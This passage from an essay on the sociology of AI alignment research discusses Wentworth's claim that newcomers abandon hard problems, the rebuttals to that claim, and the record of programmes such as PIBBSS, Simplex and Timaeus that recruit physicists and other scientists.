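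He imagines two computer science graduates who enter through MATS or a similar programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard but has made no progress, and she leaves for policy work. Bob has some small results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. This can happen even if neither Bob nor his funders think his problem is more important than Alice's.

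In a hypothetical example, 50 newcomers choose an easy problem and 50 choose a hard one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem continue, but only 40% of those on the hard one do. After three years, about 26 people are left on the easy problem and three on the hard one.

This mechanism works through who stays in the field, while "selection effect" has so far referred to who gets in. New kinds of recruits would face the same pressure unless they made visible progress. Wentworth thinks physicists would make such progress, because in his experience they quickly see ways to start on the hard problems. He says most newcomers sense that a problem is difficult, turn away from it and find a reason why an easier one is good enough. He blames student clubs linked to effective altruism for recruiting undergraduates who know too little, and thinks the work requires roughly the skill of a postdoctoral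 physicist. He would also like the physicists to form a mostly separate community.

Some of this is factually wrong, at least for MATS. Only about a fifth of its fellows in the four or so cohorts before Wentworth's post were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Fewer applicants came through student groups than through personal recommendations or posts on X.

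A more basic reply, from one reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment*, is that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation by tractability. Experts disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so someone who works only on what they believe is a hard problem may spend years on a question that turns out not to matter. Another participant recalled that many academics had dismissed GPT-2 as a superficial trick, although scaling up such models later produced much more capable systems. Researchers who work on a tractable problem learn something whether or not they chose well, because their experiments can fail.

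It is unclear whether physicists would do better. One organiser in France sought recruits mainly for their intellectual ability, approaching International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students of an elite university. He found that the people who succeeded in the long run were those motivated by the problem and willing to share their work. This is only one recruiter's experience. He expected the objection that the people he approached were too young, but thought even this small test was better evidence than Wentworth's speculation.

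Wentworth said in the discussion that he values physicists more for how much applied mathematics they know than for raw intelligence. People usually get started on a hard problem, he wrote, by noticing that it resembles a familiar one and borrowing the tools used there. This habit also creates bias. Someone trained in statistical physics will notice the parts of a network that behave like a gas and may overlook those that don't, much as the phage group overlooked chemistry. A separate community would make this bias harder to correct, because fewer outsiders would read its work.

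Some theorists also rejected the argument. A co-organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth held up as a model, thought blanket dismissals of other people's work were silly and called SAEs exciting. Shai, who disagrees with much mainstream research, said people like him had to show their approach worked better. He warned against settling into the role of an outsider with interesting ideas and no results.

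Wentworth himself qualified his argument when it came to interpretability. He still thought about 90% of the work was poor, but he found the field's culture closer to what he wanted and the pressures on its researchers less harmful. If powerful AI were ten times further away, he wrote, the field might plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems. His argument therefore better describes how people leave hard questions in general than what is wrong with interpretability.

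### What recruits from other sciences have produced

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) has tried a broader version of this recruitment. Its fellowships bring in researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and economics and pair them with mentors who already work on AI safety. PIBBSS hopes its fellows will use methods they already have, whereas ARENA starts by teaching a shared set of methods.

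Simplex is probably PIBBSS's clearest success in interpretability. Shai did part of the work on belief states as a PIBBSS affiliate, and the result led to Simplex, which has its own staff and mentoring stream. But he had begun the project with a grant from elsewhere, so he might have finished it without PIBBSS. He also already had the relevant expertise, so the programme may have mattered mostly for the money, colleagues and time it provided.

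Nobody seems to have published a comparison between PIBBSS fellows and similar scientists who applied but did not get in. Without one, we can't tell how many fellows would have turned to AI safety anyway, or how many went back to their old fields. Judging the programme by Simplex may overstate its average results, because people remember projects that worked.

The organisations are not independent tests of the idea either, because Timaeus, Simplex and PIBBSS cooperate closely. Simplex and PIBBSS were partners in the five-day conference on theoretical alignment that Timaeus held in Berkeley in August 2025. If the three groups' research agendas look alike in a few years, shared meetings and shared readers could explain it as much as a shared background in mathematics and physics.

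Funders who already wanted such work also helped. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) describes Simplex as a grantee of the Astera Institute, where one of the researchers who wrote about learning mechanics is also affiliated. An AI safety research grant supports Saphra, who studies training. These researchers might have asked the same questions without such support, but they would have found it harder to spend years on them.

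The results so far are mostly papers and theories, with few signs that other interpretability researchers have changed what they do. Simplex has good evidence from small transformers, and Timaeus has a way to describe how models change during training. Neither has yet influenced the field as much as SAEs did within a year of Anthropic's first paper on them. The comparison is a little unfair, because SAEs had a large company's backing and newcomers could try them in an afternoon.

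In January 2026, Timaeus was looking for both research engineers and research scientists, so even a programme built on algebraic geometry needs people who can write code. Simplex asks applicants for deep knowledge of at least one quantitative field, usually at doctoral level, and also wants people who build things. Specialists still need much of what ARENA teaches, but they can learn it after they have a research question of their own.

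Many suitable scientists may never apply. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, Saphra said academics had long viewed the safety community as they would "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A programme that requires concern about catastrophe will miss people who are only curious. Simon and colleagues may reach more of these people by offering introductory materials and open questions to anyone who wants to know why deep learning works.
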